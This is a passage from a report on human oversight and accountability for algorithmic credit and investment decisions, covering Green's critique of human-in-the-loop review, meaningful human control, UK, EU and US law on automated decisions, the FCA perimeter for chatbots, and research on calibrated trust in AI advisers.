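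Green argues that a ban on solely automated decisions is easy to avoid, because an agency can appoint someone to approve whatever the system produces. Giving that person real discretion does not solve the problem, since in most of the studies Green reviews, people defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. The policies that ask for meaningful input never define it, though they suggest that the overseer should have authority to disagree, understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. Green finds little evidence that these conditions improve decisions or that people can meet them. He also objects that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions.

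Green's second charge is that ineffective oversight still makes a flawed system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, in sentencing. The court knew of doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It then upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because judges have no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change a sentence, and letting it change one leaves the doubts about it unresolved.

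Oversight can also shift blame from the people who deploy a system to the people who oversee it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a false facial recognition match, the system's vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more careful, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

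Elish, a researcher who studies automation, calls a person in the investigators' position a "moral crumple zone", because the human operator absorbs the blame when a larger system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous drug, where the nurse who was supposed to catch the mistake is blamed. Crootof and colleagues describe a 2017 case in which the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* hit another ship and ten sailors died. The type on the steering display was so small that neither helmsman realised which station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to build a modified version of the same system and install it on its destroyers over the next decade.

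Green would replace this kind of oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and produce evidence that the proposed overseers can do what the agency expects of them. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. Staff would still bear some responsibility, but how much would depend on whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to succeed.

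Much of this applies to a bank. Green notes that some of his documents also cover private organisations, and a loan officer's attention is no more reliable than a caseworker's. A bank can also advertise its model's precision, then hold its reviewers responsible when something goes wrong. If a loan officer with forty cases a day misses the porter's stray payment, the workload his manager set is part of the cause. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which includes opaque credit scoring among its examples, warns that overseers without training, competence or authority could be worse than none, because they give the system false legitimacy.

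Other parts of the critique depend on the state's special position. A person under arrest cannot choose a different police force, but a refused borrower can try another lender, though that lender may use the same purchased score. Nobody votes on a bank's lending model, so Green's public approval has no direct equivalent, and the nearest substitutes are the bank's board and its regulator. A lender also has a financial reason to notice bad loans, which show up as losses, but consumers most need a safeguard against wrongful refusals, which don't.

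The critique applies less strongly to people who oversee a system as a whole. Green wants more of this oversight and wants leaders to be accountable for it. Even for individual cases, he says it is an open question whether better-designed oversight could help, and he cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His evidence is reason to ask a firm to prove that its reviewers help, but it isn't enough to conclude that reviewers never can.

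### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that a person can be in the loop without having control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on, for example, lacks the information and the options to control anything. The paper proposes two necessary conditions for control, which the two philosophers developed for autonomous weapons but meant to apply more widely.

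The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. They test this by asking what would happen if things were different. Suppose that a lender's reason for refusing people is that they cannot afford the loan. Its system tracks that reason if

- it would refuse an applicant who could not afford the loan, and
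- it would not refuse her on that ground if she could.

Both have to hold over a reasonable range of circumstances, including some that the designers never tested. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the failure with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did well, but an inspection showed that it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. Similarly, a credit model that relies on postcodes may do well on past loans and then reject a nurse with a secure income because of where she lives.

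The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or works with the system must understand its capabilities and possible effects, and be in a fair position to take responsibility for them. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where a driver who could not control the car is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. With complex systems, someone other than the operator may be responsible. A pilot relies on engineers and inspectors, and if the cockpit made it impossible for him to act correctly through no fault of his own, they are responsible instead. By the same reasoning, a loan officer whose screen leaves out the name behind a missed payment is not the right person to blame for accepting it. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment in which 274 people supervised a simulated drone, makes the related recommendation that designers give overseers the knowledge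 and the power to intervene that moral responsibility requires.

Neither condition requires a person to be involved in every case. A system may track the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers, provided those are the relevant reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that meaningful control does not guarantee good conduct. For example, if the SEC was right about Schwab, the cash in its robo-adviser portfolios closely tracked the company's wish for income.

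An AI agent may also follow a customer's immediate instruction but miss the purpose behind it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a difference between proximal reasons, which are close to the action, and distal reasons, which are further away and more general. For example, a customer needs £15,000 for a house deposit in March. She tells her savings agent to find the best interest rate, and it moves the money into an account she cannot touch for a year. The agent followed her instruction, and if she approved the transfer based only on the rate, her approval did not protect her plan.

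This account of meaningful human control leaves open whose reasons count. A lender might consider only its own profit or also the harm that a default does to the borrower, and a model could follow either policy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about whose reasons count, and *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that the concept remains vague and contested in law.

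### An accurate model that cannot hear an appeal

Suppose the lender in the earlier example, whose model gets 8% of borderline cases wrong, finds that its loan officers get 12% wrong when they decide alone. The model uses only the file, so an applicant has no way to give it any other information.

The error-correction argument does not justify having a loan officer review every case. With the habits assumed earlier, he would reverse more correct decisions than wrong ones, because fewer than one decision in eleven is wrong. Appeals are more likely to involve errors, because people who appeal often have a reason. If 40 of 100 appellants were wrongly refused, the same officer corrects 20 of those refusals and wrongly reverses 3 of the other 60, leaving 23 errors instead of 40. He should do better still if the appellants bring documents that the model never had. The argument therefore calls for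 a person to review appeals, even one who judges risk less accurately than the model.

The argument from circumstances is also a reason to involve a person earlier in the process. An average error rate of 8% can hide a group for whom the model does badly. If one applicant in ten has recently lost a job or a partner, and the model misjudges 35% of them and 5% of everyone else, the average is still 8%. The lender could ask about such events on the form and send those applications to an analyst before deciding, which would make the analyst a human in the loop. Green's own scheme supports this. He would rely mainly on the algorithm, perhaps under supervision, when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. He would have people make the decisions that need a lot of discretion, and let them use the algorithm only if research shows that it helps.

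Accountability for a lending model requires a manager who understands it, can change or withdraw it, and will answer for the pattern of its decisions, but it doesn't require a person to review each case. Even a very accurate model needs such a manager, because it will still harm some people. The appeals officer should answer for his own rulings, but only to the extent that the lender gave him the time and information to make them properly.

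Respect for applicants also requires an appeals officer, whether or not he reduces errors. Suppose that only 4 of the 100 appellants were wrongly refused. The officer corrects 2 of these refusals and wrongly reverses about 5 others, so errors rise from 4 to about 7. If only accuracy mattered, the lender should stop hearing appeals. Someone who believes the lender owes people a hearing will accept the three extra mistakes, or try to reduce them by letting the officer reverse a refusal only on new evidence. Some of the loans granted by mistake will go to people who cannot repay them.

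Appeals also help only the people who make them. The porter doesn't know about the stranger's missed payment and may assume the bank had a good reason to refuse her. To find people like her, someone at the bank would have to sample unchallenged refusals and check the facts with the applicants.

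## Who is legally answerable

British, EU and American law all allow lenders to refuse a loan without a person deciding the case, though the EU attaches conditions. All three make somebody answerable for the result. Some duties fall on a firm and its managers whatever technology they use. Others protect the person affected by a particular decision, and the EU has added duties on how developers design the system. One bad refusal can breach some of these duties but not others.

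### The firm and its managers

Since July 2023 the UK's Consumer Duty has required financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. According to Mills, products must meet customers' needs and offer fair value, and firms must communicate in a way that lets customers make informed decisions. The same duty applies whether a firm uses a chatbot or a call centre. Firms must also avoid causing harm they can foresee, so a bank could be in breach if it knew its files often mixed up people with similar names and did nothing about it, although the Duty doesn't oblige it to lend to the hospital porter.

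Under the Senior Managers Regime, a named senior manager can also be answerable. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the FCA can penalise her if it can show that she didn't take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take. Suppose the loan officer misses the stray payment in the porter's file. His senior manager is not answerable merely because he made that mistake. She might be if her monthly reports showed that reviewers had ninety seconds for each file and she never asked whether anyone could check a file in that time.

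Mills values this personal accountability because a firm racing to grow may treat fines as a cost of doing business. It also partly addresses the concern that penalties fall only on shareholders. But it does not compensate the customer, who can't sue solely for a breach of the Consumer Duty. She has to complain to the firm and then, if still dissatisfied, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay her.

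In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice that describes what it expects of firms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the 20 case studies create no new requirements. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), senior managers don't have to master the technical detail of a model, but they need to understand it well enough to challenge it. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms deployed tools before settling who would govern them, so staff had no clear way to raise risks when they emerged.

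A firm that buys a model from a vendor keeps these duties. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, under which a business is likewise responsible for what a supplier's AI agent does when the business uses it. The article also cites a Bank of England and FCA survey, published on 26 October 2026, in which 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material came from third parties, and 81% of respondents relied on the vendor's assurances and contract terms to control such systems. A senior manager may therefore have to answer for a model she knows mainly from what the vendor has told her.

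### American advisers and lenders

In the United States, the duties depend more on the kind of business. A registered investment adviser's fiduciary duty comes from the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The SEC divides it into a duty of care, which includes advising in the client's best interest based on a reasonable understanding of their aims, and a duty of loyalty, which includes disclosing conflicts of interest. A stockbroker who recommends an investment to a retail customer owes a separate duty under a 2019 rule, Regulation Best Interest. Advisers and brokers still owe these duties when they use an algorithm.

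Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must identify what lowered her score rather than just say that the score was too low, and the rule has no exception for models that are hard to interpret. If the refusal was based on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors.

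An American porter in the same position should therefore learn that a missed payment counted against her, and she would know at once that it wasn't hers. In Britain, the Consumer Credit Act 1974 requires a lender that refuses a loan because of information from a credit bureau to say so and identify the bureau, but not to say which entry led to the refusal. A porter there would have to request her file and find the entry herself. Neither law requires a person to have looked at her file.

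### Decisions that no person takes

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A lender relying on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

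The word "solely" leaves a gap. A credit bureau can say that it only calculates a score and that the lender decides, while the lender says that its staff decide and the score is only one input. The Court of Justice of the EU addressed this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it explained the method in general terms but cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose which facts it had used and how it weighed them.

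The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that a narrower reading would leave the applicant without protection, because the bureau would not owe her an explanation of a decision and the lender might not know how the score worked. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the article applies even if the applicant never objects.

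The ruling would not make the porter's bureau the decision-maker, because the bureau supplied a file and the bank's own model turned it into a 7% risk of default. Any decision was therefore the bank's. A bank that bought a finished score and refused nearly everyone below a fixed number would be closer to the German case.

UK courts are not bound by the SCHUFA ruling, which came after Brexit, and Parliament has since changed the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with four articles:

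- Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In judging this, one must consider how far profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, produced the result.
- Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use especially sensitive data, such as health records.
- Article 22C requires safeguards for all significant solely automated decisions. The firm must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
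- Article 22D lets the government make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

The UK used to ban automated credit decisions, such as refusals, unless they fit one of three exceptions. It now permits most of them with safeguards, though the lender still needs a lawful basis for using the data.

### Three hundred refusals a day

The UK Act does not define "meaningful" any further. The fullest explanations are in guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 and similar guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner. Both require more than a token gesture. Human involvement is meaningful when someone with the authority and competence to change the result considers the relevant information and has a real influence on the decision before it takes effect.

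Suppose a bank's model recommends refusals and a reviewer has to confirm each one. The reviewer is a trained credit analyst, and his contract allows him to override any of them. He confirms 300 a day, spending about ten seconds on each. Over a month of 20 working days, he confirms 6,000 refusals and changes none.

The reviewer has the competence and, on paper, the authority. But he can't read a bureau file in ten seconds, let alone compare it with the application form, so he is not considering the relevant information. Nothing in his record suggests that he influences the decisions. If the model is wrong in only 1% of these cases, he has confirmed about 60 wrongful refusals. Under Article 22A, the bank must consider the role of profiling, which here produces practically the whole result. A court or regulator would very probably treat these as solely automated decisions.

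The bank would then owe all 6,000 applicants the safeguards in Article 22C, but the refusals would not be void. A bank that sincerely believed its reviewer counted might have provided none of these safeguards, which would put it in breach thousands of times a month. In the EU the bank would also have to show that an exception applied, for example that automation was necessary for entering into the contract.

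A quick review doesn't automatically fail the test. The law sets no minimum time, and checking that an applicant is under 18 takes a few seconds. But the test applies to each decision, so if the reviewer spent 15 minutes on each of 20 difficult applications and waved the other 280 through, the 20 might pass and the 280 would still fail. The manager who set the cut-offs wouldn't help the bank much either, because although she shaped every result, she took no part in deciding any particular application.

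At 7%, the porter falls in the middle band, where the loan officer decides. If he does the job properly, she has no rights under Article 22C, while an applicant whom the bank refuses automatically at 9% can demand that a person intervene. The porter can still ask the bank and the bureau to correct inaccurate data, and she can complain. The rule also gives a firm that wants to avoid the safeguards a reason to describe cursory review as a human decision, much as Green predicted.

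### How developers must design for oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without adequate checking.

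The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud, and pricing life and health insurance. It doesn't include investment advice, so Article 14 doesn't apply to most robo-advisers. The developer has the main design duties. Under Article 26, the lender that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A bank that builds and uses its own model has both sets of duties.

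For a loan officer, compliance with Article 14 might mean a screen that shows the name and address recorded with a missed payment, warns when an applicant is unlike those in the model's training data, and has a working override button. An officer with all of that could still confirm 300 refusals in 50 minutes. Because Article 14 concerns what the system allows an overseer to do, a lender could comply with it and still fail the GDPR test, which depends on what the officer did in a particular case.

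These duties do not yet apply to credit scoring. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other listed uses. Until then, a borrower in the EU depends mainly on Article 22 and ordinary financial regulation.

### Whether the UK framework is sound

Mills concluded that the UK's overall framework "remains sound". The firms he heard from wanted to know how to comply with the Senior Managers Regime as they automated more, but none wanted to change its model of accountability. When the FCA published the review in July 2026, its chair, Ashley Alder, said that relying on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime had been critical to keeping pace with AI.

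Two of Mills's seven recommendations bear directly on who is answerable. The first is to secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter, and the third is to monitor the move to autonomous systems and adapt the rules as it happens. The other five would

- strengthen coordination between regulators,
- expand the FCA's AI Lab, where firms test systems with the regulator,
- lay the foundations for agents that act in financial markets,
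- give the FCA's supervisors AI tools of their own, and
- create a public-interest AI service to help people manage their money.

The recommendation on autonomy follows from Mills's finding that the rules work better at some points on his scale of human roles than at others. The Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty work well as long as AI assists or recommends. They get harder to apply once a person only approves an agent's actions, and harder still when she only monitors them. The same manager is formally accountable throughout, but she may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control over a system that changes over time and makes thousands of small decisions. A customer's one-time consent at sign-up may also not be enough for an agent that acts for years.

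For now, Mills suggests clearer guidance rather than new rules. The guidance would cover what counts as reasonable steps for a senior manager and how firms can keep consent meaningful. He acknowledges that the problem may ease if future models become less opaque, or if better testing tools let managers check what they are answerable for.

The Bank of England and FCA survey suggests there is some time to settle this question. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. The respondents don't represent the whole sector, but the survey is better evidence than Mills had in July for his claim that most agents remained limited and subject to human oversight.

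Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the regulator's response in a speech on 19 October 2026, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the FCA is building six of the seven recommendations into its current work. Instead of creating the public-interest service, it will build on existing projects, such as an international regulators' event on tools that help investors spot scams and question unreliable AI outputs. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that firms' incident reports must cover significant AI failures and near misses.

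The FCA plans to develop a framework for AI agents with industry, other regulators and AI developers. It would cover how an agent proves its identity, what authority a customer has delegated to it, how it carries out transactions and who is accountable. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) notes that the FCA set no deadline. Legal 500 reports that the FCA, the CMA and the regulators for data protection and communications have jointly stated that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

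The FCA also cautioned firms against relying too heavily on a human in the loop. According to Mondaq, a firm that relies on people stepping in to prevent poor outcomes should consider whether to change the model or how it uses it. For example, if a bank's loan officers keep finding other people's debts in applicants' files, this would mean fixing how the bank matches names to records.

### How a chatbot stays outside the perimeter

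All of these UK financial duties apply only to regulated firms. Suppose a woman with £20,000 to invest gives a general-purpose chatbot her age, income and pension details and asks which of three funds she should buy. It recommends one, and she buys it on an investment platform. A human adviser who made the same recommendation in the course of business would have needed FCA authorisation and would have had to check that the fund suited her. She could also have complained to the ombudsman.

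An investor who buys a fund on a chatbot's recommendation may find that nobody is legally answerable for that recommendation. The investment platform and the fund manager are both regulated, but the platform only carried out her order and the fund manager gave her no advice. The company behind the chatbot influenced her purchase more than either, but in the FCA's view it does not need authorisation.

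The UK regulates activities rather than influence. According to Mills, a business comes within the regulatory perimeter if it carries on a specified activity, such as advising, in relation to a specified product, and does so "by way of business", meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. Legal 500 reports that Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told MPs on 13 October 2026 that tools offering general information rather than an individualised recommendation are currently outside regulation altogether. A tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside.

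Rathi's distinction fits a chatbot that explains what an index fund is, but it fits the woman's conversation poorly because she got a recommendation based on her own circumstances. Mills himself says that such outputs are likely to resemble regulated activity, and he wants lawyers to examine how the "by way of business" test applies to a product that answers questions on any subject. The solicitor Fatchett goes further in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026). He challenges the FCA's position that users of general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice, though he accepts that there are legal complications. If he is right, the chatbot's provider may already need authorisation, and the issue is enforcing the current rules more than changing them.

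### Whether the perimeter should move

Mills recommended that the FCA review the perimeter within three to six months of his July report, or by early January 2027. The review would examine how people use general-purpose chatbots for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm results. The FCA would then amend its guidance, recommend that the government change the perimeter, or keep the present approach. The FCA cannot change the perimeter itself because the Treasury defines it.

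COVER, a trade magazine, quotes Rusu as saying that the FCA's answer is "to make the existing boundary clearer", not simply to expand its remit. She called on AI providers to add clear and consistent disclaimers to financial information and advice. Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said that it would not advocate a change in the law, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Rathi was a little more open to change, telling MPs that the regulatory perimeter may eventually have to shift but that this was a question for society and Parliament.

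There are good reasons to leave the regulatory boundary where it is. Only about 9% of UK consumers take traditional regulated advice, and a chatbot gives the rest help they could not otherwise afford. A provider that had to check suitability before answering any pension question might block such questions in the UK, which would most hurt people without an adviser. The FCA also has other tools. Rathi pointed to its existing powers under financial, competition, consumer and money-laundering law, and to joint work with the CMA and other regulators. Consumer law applies to AI companies whether or not the FCA authorises them, although Mills cites a Law Commission finding that how well this law works depends on the context and that it may need reform.

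Regulated firms complain of unequal treatment. *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, in Investment International, quotes Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and financial advisers, welcoming a rethink that keeps "a level playing field for regulated firms". PIMFA's members have an interest in burdening their rivals, but their complaint has substance. A new UK permission called targeted support lets an authorised firm make recommendations only for groups of similar customers, while a chatbot can tailor its answer to one person without any permission.

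A clear disclaimer might correct many users' false belief that they are protected. But it would not help the woman in the example if the fund turned out to be unsuitable, because she would still have nobody to compensate her. Mondaq points out that the FCA hasn't explained whether providers may ignore the request.

The argument for moving the line will get stronger if chatbot companies start earning money from their recommendations. Mills warns that referral fees, paid placement and preferential routing could become established before the rules cover them. If a provider took a commission on one of the three funds, it would have the same kind of conflict of interest as Schwab had over its customers' cash, but without an adviser's duty to disclose it.

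A narrower option is the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can bring a particular activity under FCA rules without requiring the company behind it to seek full authorisation. Mondaq suggests that the FCA could use the regime to make disclaimers compulsory. The regime could also support a rule that chatbots disclose any payment connected with a product they recommend. Such rules would leave people free to ask about their pensions, but wouldn't give the woman a right to compensation for bad advice. She would have that right only if Parliament or the Treasury made the provider answerable for the advice itself.

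## How trust in AI advisers is earned and lost

Trust, trustworthiness and reliance are different things, and each can change without the others. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a service will help when the customer stands to lose if it doesn't. Trustworthiness is how far the service deserves that trust. Reliance is acting on the service's advice. A customer who buys a fund because a chatbot recommended it has relied on the chatbot, whether or not she says she trusts it. If a bank fixes a fault in its advice software, the advice becomes more trustworthy, but customers who never knew about the fault will trust it no more than before.

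*The Relationship Between Performance and Trust in AI in E-Finance* (Maier, Menold and McComb, 2022) divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. The SEC's complaint against Schwab was about integrity rather than ability, and also raised doubts about benevolence.

### Calibrated trust

| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable service | A saver follows a robo-adviser's suitable, low-cost portfolio and stays invested when prices fall | A saver rejects the same portfolio and leaves her pension money in cash for twenty years |
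| Unreliable service | A borrower believes a chatbot's false claim that he can ignore a court letter about a debt | A borrower doubts the same claim and rings a debt charity |

Trust is calibrated when it is high where the service is reliable and low where it is not, as with the saver who follows the portfolio and the borrower who rings the charity. The other two people lose money, one by trusting too little and the other by trusting too much. The same service can be reliable on one question and unreliable on another. For example, a chatbot that explains compound interest well may still get a tax threshold wrong.

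A firm usually gains from high trust in either row, but its customers may not. Suppose a service makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are suitable, and customers accept half of each kind. A friendlier design raises acceptance to 70% of each. Customers now accept 63 suitable recommendations instead of 45, and 7 unsuitable ones instead of 5. If a suitable recommendation is worth *G* to a customer and an unsuitable one costs *H*, customers as a group gain only if

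18*G* > 2*H*, or *H* < 9*G*

A service that switches savings accounts would probably pass, since a poor switch costs the customer a little interest, but one that recommends pension transfers might fail, because a bad transfer can cost someone a guaranteed income for life. Both would serve customers better by helping them tell suitable recommendations from unsuitable ones than by making every recommendation more persuasive.

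### Watching it perform

The obvious way to calibrate trust in a service is to watch how well it performs. Maier and colleagues had 45 people play a 30-turn investment game. Each player started with $5 and on every turn divided the money among four fictional stocks and an AI that would invest it for them. The players then saw their own return beside the AI's. Those who finished with more money than they started with could earn up to $5 on top of a $5 fee. The researchers used the share given to the AI to measure trust, though strictly it measures reliance.

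Players changed the AI's share only about once every three turns. When they did, they responded to the gap between the AI's return and their own. If the AI's return was 10 percentage points higher, the change in its share was on average 11.5 points higher than when the returns were equal. But the gap explained only about 14% of the variation in these changes, and less than 4% once the researchers included the turns on which players changed nothing. The AI's return alone explained about 5%, and the player's own return about 2%. Players seem to have judged the AI more by how its return compared with theirs than by its return alone.

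One rule of the game may have inflated this link. The AI's chance of doing worse than the player equalled the share of money the player had given it, so someone who gave it 90% had a 90% chance of seeing it do worse. That person also had much more room to lower the share than to raise it. Some players would therefore have cut the AI's share after bad results even if they had ignored those results.

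Returns are also a poor guide to the quality of a real robo-adviser. Suppose one robo-adviser is expected to return one percentage point a year more than another, while luck typically moves the gap between their monthly returns by two points either way. Over ten years, the better one should lead by roughly 10 points, but luck typically moves the total gap by about 22 (2 × √120). A customer who chose by ten years of results would pick the worse one about one time in three. Customers learn more from experience with a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours or fees, because they soon find out whether its answers were right.

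### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People may also judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, based on their applications. Participants first watched forecasts being made by an algorithm, a human, both or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often, even if they had seen it beat the human. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after both make the same mistake, and called the resulting preference algorithm aversion.

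Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference in a different situation. Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. The measure of reliance was

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A participant who first guesses 70 kg, is advised that the answer is 80 kg and settles on 74 kg scores 0.4, because they moved four-tenths of the way towards the advice. Participants moved further towards the same advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people.

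The two results are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that the 2015 paper is about what happens after people see an algorithm err, though others have cited it as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general. Their own participants had seen no errors. Appreciation also weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. People who made forecasts for a living relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

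Bianchi and Brière describe two later experiments on investing. Niszczota and Kaszás asked people whether they wanted a human's or an algorithm's advice on share prices and found no general aversion to algorithms, but 57% preferred the human when told that both performed equally well. Participants also thought algorithms were less effective at tasks requiring moral judgement, such as excluding controversial companies from a portfolio.

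In the other experiment, Germann and Merkle had participants, mostly business and economics students, choose ten times between a human fund manager and an investment algorithm. When fees were equal, 56% chose the algorithm, and when fees differed, 80% chose the cheaper option. Past returns strongly influenced their choices, but participants did not abandon the algorithm faster than the human after poor forecasts. This may be because investors expect any manager, human or algorithm, to have bad years, even though they expect a calculation to be right.

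Aversion therefore seems most likely when people have seen the algorithm fail, when the alternative is their own judgement, or when the task seems to require moral judgement. Appreciation is more likely when the question is numerical and people haven't seen how the algorithm has performed. Neither attitude is a fixed trait of consumers, and what people say about algorithms in general may not match how they respond in specific cases. In a 2019 HSBC survey cited by Bianchi and Brière, only 19% of respondents said they would trust a robo-adviser to help them choose investments, but the figure was 44% in China and 6% in Germany.

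### A say in the result

People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) ran three studies in which participants earned money for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and those of an expert-built algorithm. Participants who could adjust the algorithm's forecasts were considerably more likely to choose it, even when they could make only very small changes. In one version, they could move a forecast of a student's test score by no more than two percentile points. Participants who could make adjustments also forecast better, because the algorithm was more accurate than their unaided judgement.

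A robo-adviser could use the same effect by letting a customer move her portfolio from 60% in shares to 58%. The change would make almost no difference to her returns, but being able to make it might persuade her to accept an unsuitable portfolio as easily as a suitable one, because she can make it whatever the quality of the advice. A button that stops a trade before it goes through is different because the customer can use it to prevent a loss.

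### The name on the service

Most customers cannot judge an investment algorithm, so their trust may depend on the firm offering it. *Whose Algorithm Says So* (Lourenço, Dellaert and Donkers, 2020) tested this with an online pension tool. Users moved sliders for retirement age and risk, saw how the likely range of their retirement income changed, and received a "defensive", "neutral" or "offensive" investment profile. The researchers randomly told each user that the tool came from an insurer, a pension fund, a privately owned comparison website or a government-sponsored one, but the algorithm was always the same. They analysed answers from 1,649 Dutch workers, about a quarter of those who had started the study.

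On average, participants said they were 58.5% likely to follow the advice. Acceptance was 5.41 percentage points higher for the pension fund than for the private comparison website. The researchers attributed the firm's effect on acceptance to how expert and trustworthy people thought it was. Participants saw firms that sold their own pension products as more expert, but trusted them less than their expertise alone would predict. Being for-profit lowered a firm's trust rating further, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants rated insurers as expert but not especially trustworthy, and government websites as the reverse.

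Satisfaction with the tool mattered more. Each extra point of satisfaction on a seven-point scale was associated with a 9.2-point rise in the stated likelihood of following the advice. A pleasant interface can therefore lead people to accept advice for reasons that have little to do with its quality. These figures are based on what people said they would do, not on actual pension transfers.

It is reasonable to judge advice partly by the firm that gives it, because a firm that sells its own funds may have a reason to recommend them. But a firm's good name can also lead people to trust a service that has not earned it. Senteio and Hughes (2024) surveyed 86 American professionals through LinkedIn, asking 40 about robo-advisers and 46 about human advisers, and found that a firm's reputation raised trust in both. Cao, De Zwaan and Wong (2025), in *Building trust in robo-advisory*, interviewed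 15 young Australian students and concluded that people can transfer trust to robo-advice from the firm that offers it and from the regulatory system around it. Both studies are small, and the students did not use robo-advice, so the studies are better evidence of where people look for reassurance than of how much it affects them.

Trust in regulation is misplaced when people assume protections that do not exist. Someone who knows that a bank must handle complaints fairly may expect the same of ChatGPT.

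### Explanations and a human manner

An explanation can build trust in two ways. Bianchi and Brière, following Jacovi and colleagues, distinguish intrinsic trust, which people gain when an algorithm's reasoning matches what they already believe, from extrinsic trust, which comes from its results. A customer who reads that her portfolio holds few shares because she needs the money in two years can check that reason against her own plans. An explanation of the statistical method would give her much less to check.

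In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, cited by Maier and colleagues, people who used an automated aid and saw it make errors then distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers explained why the aid might err. The explanation restored trust and increased reliance even when the aid did not warrant them. More transparency can therefore move people from too little trust to too much. Only an experiment that includes bad recommendations can show whether explanations also help consumers spot them.

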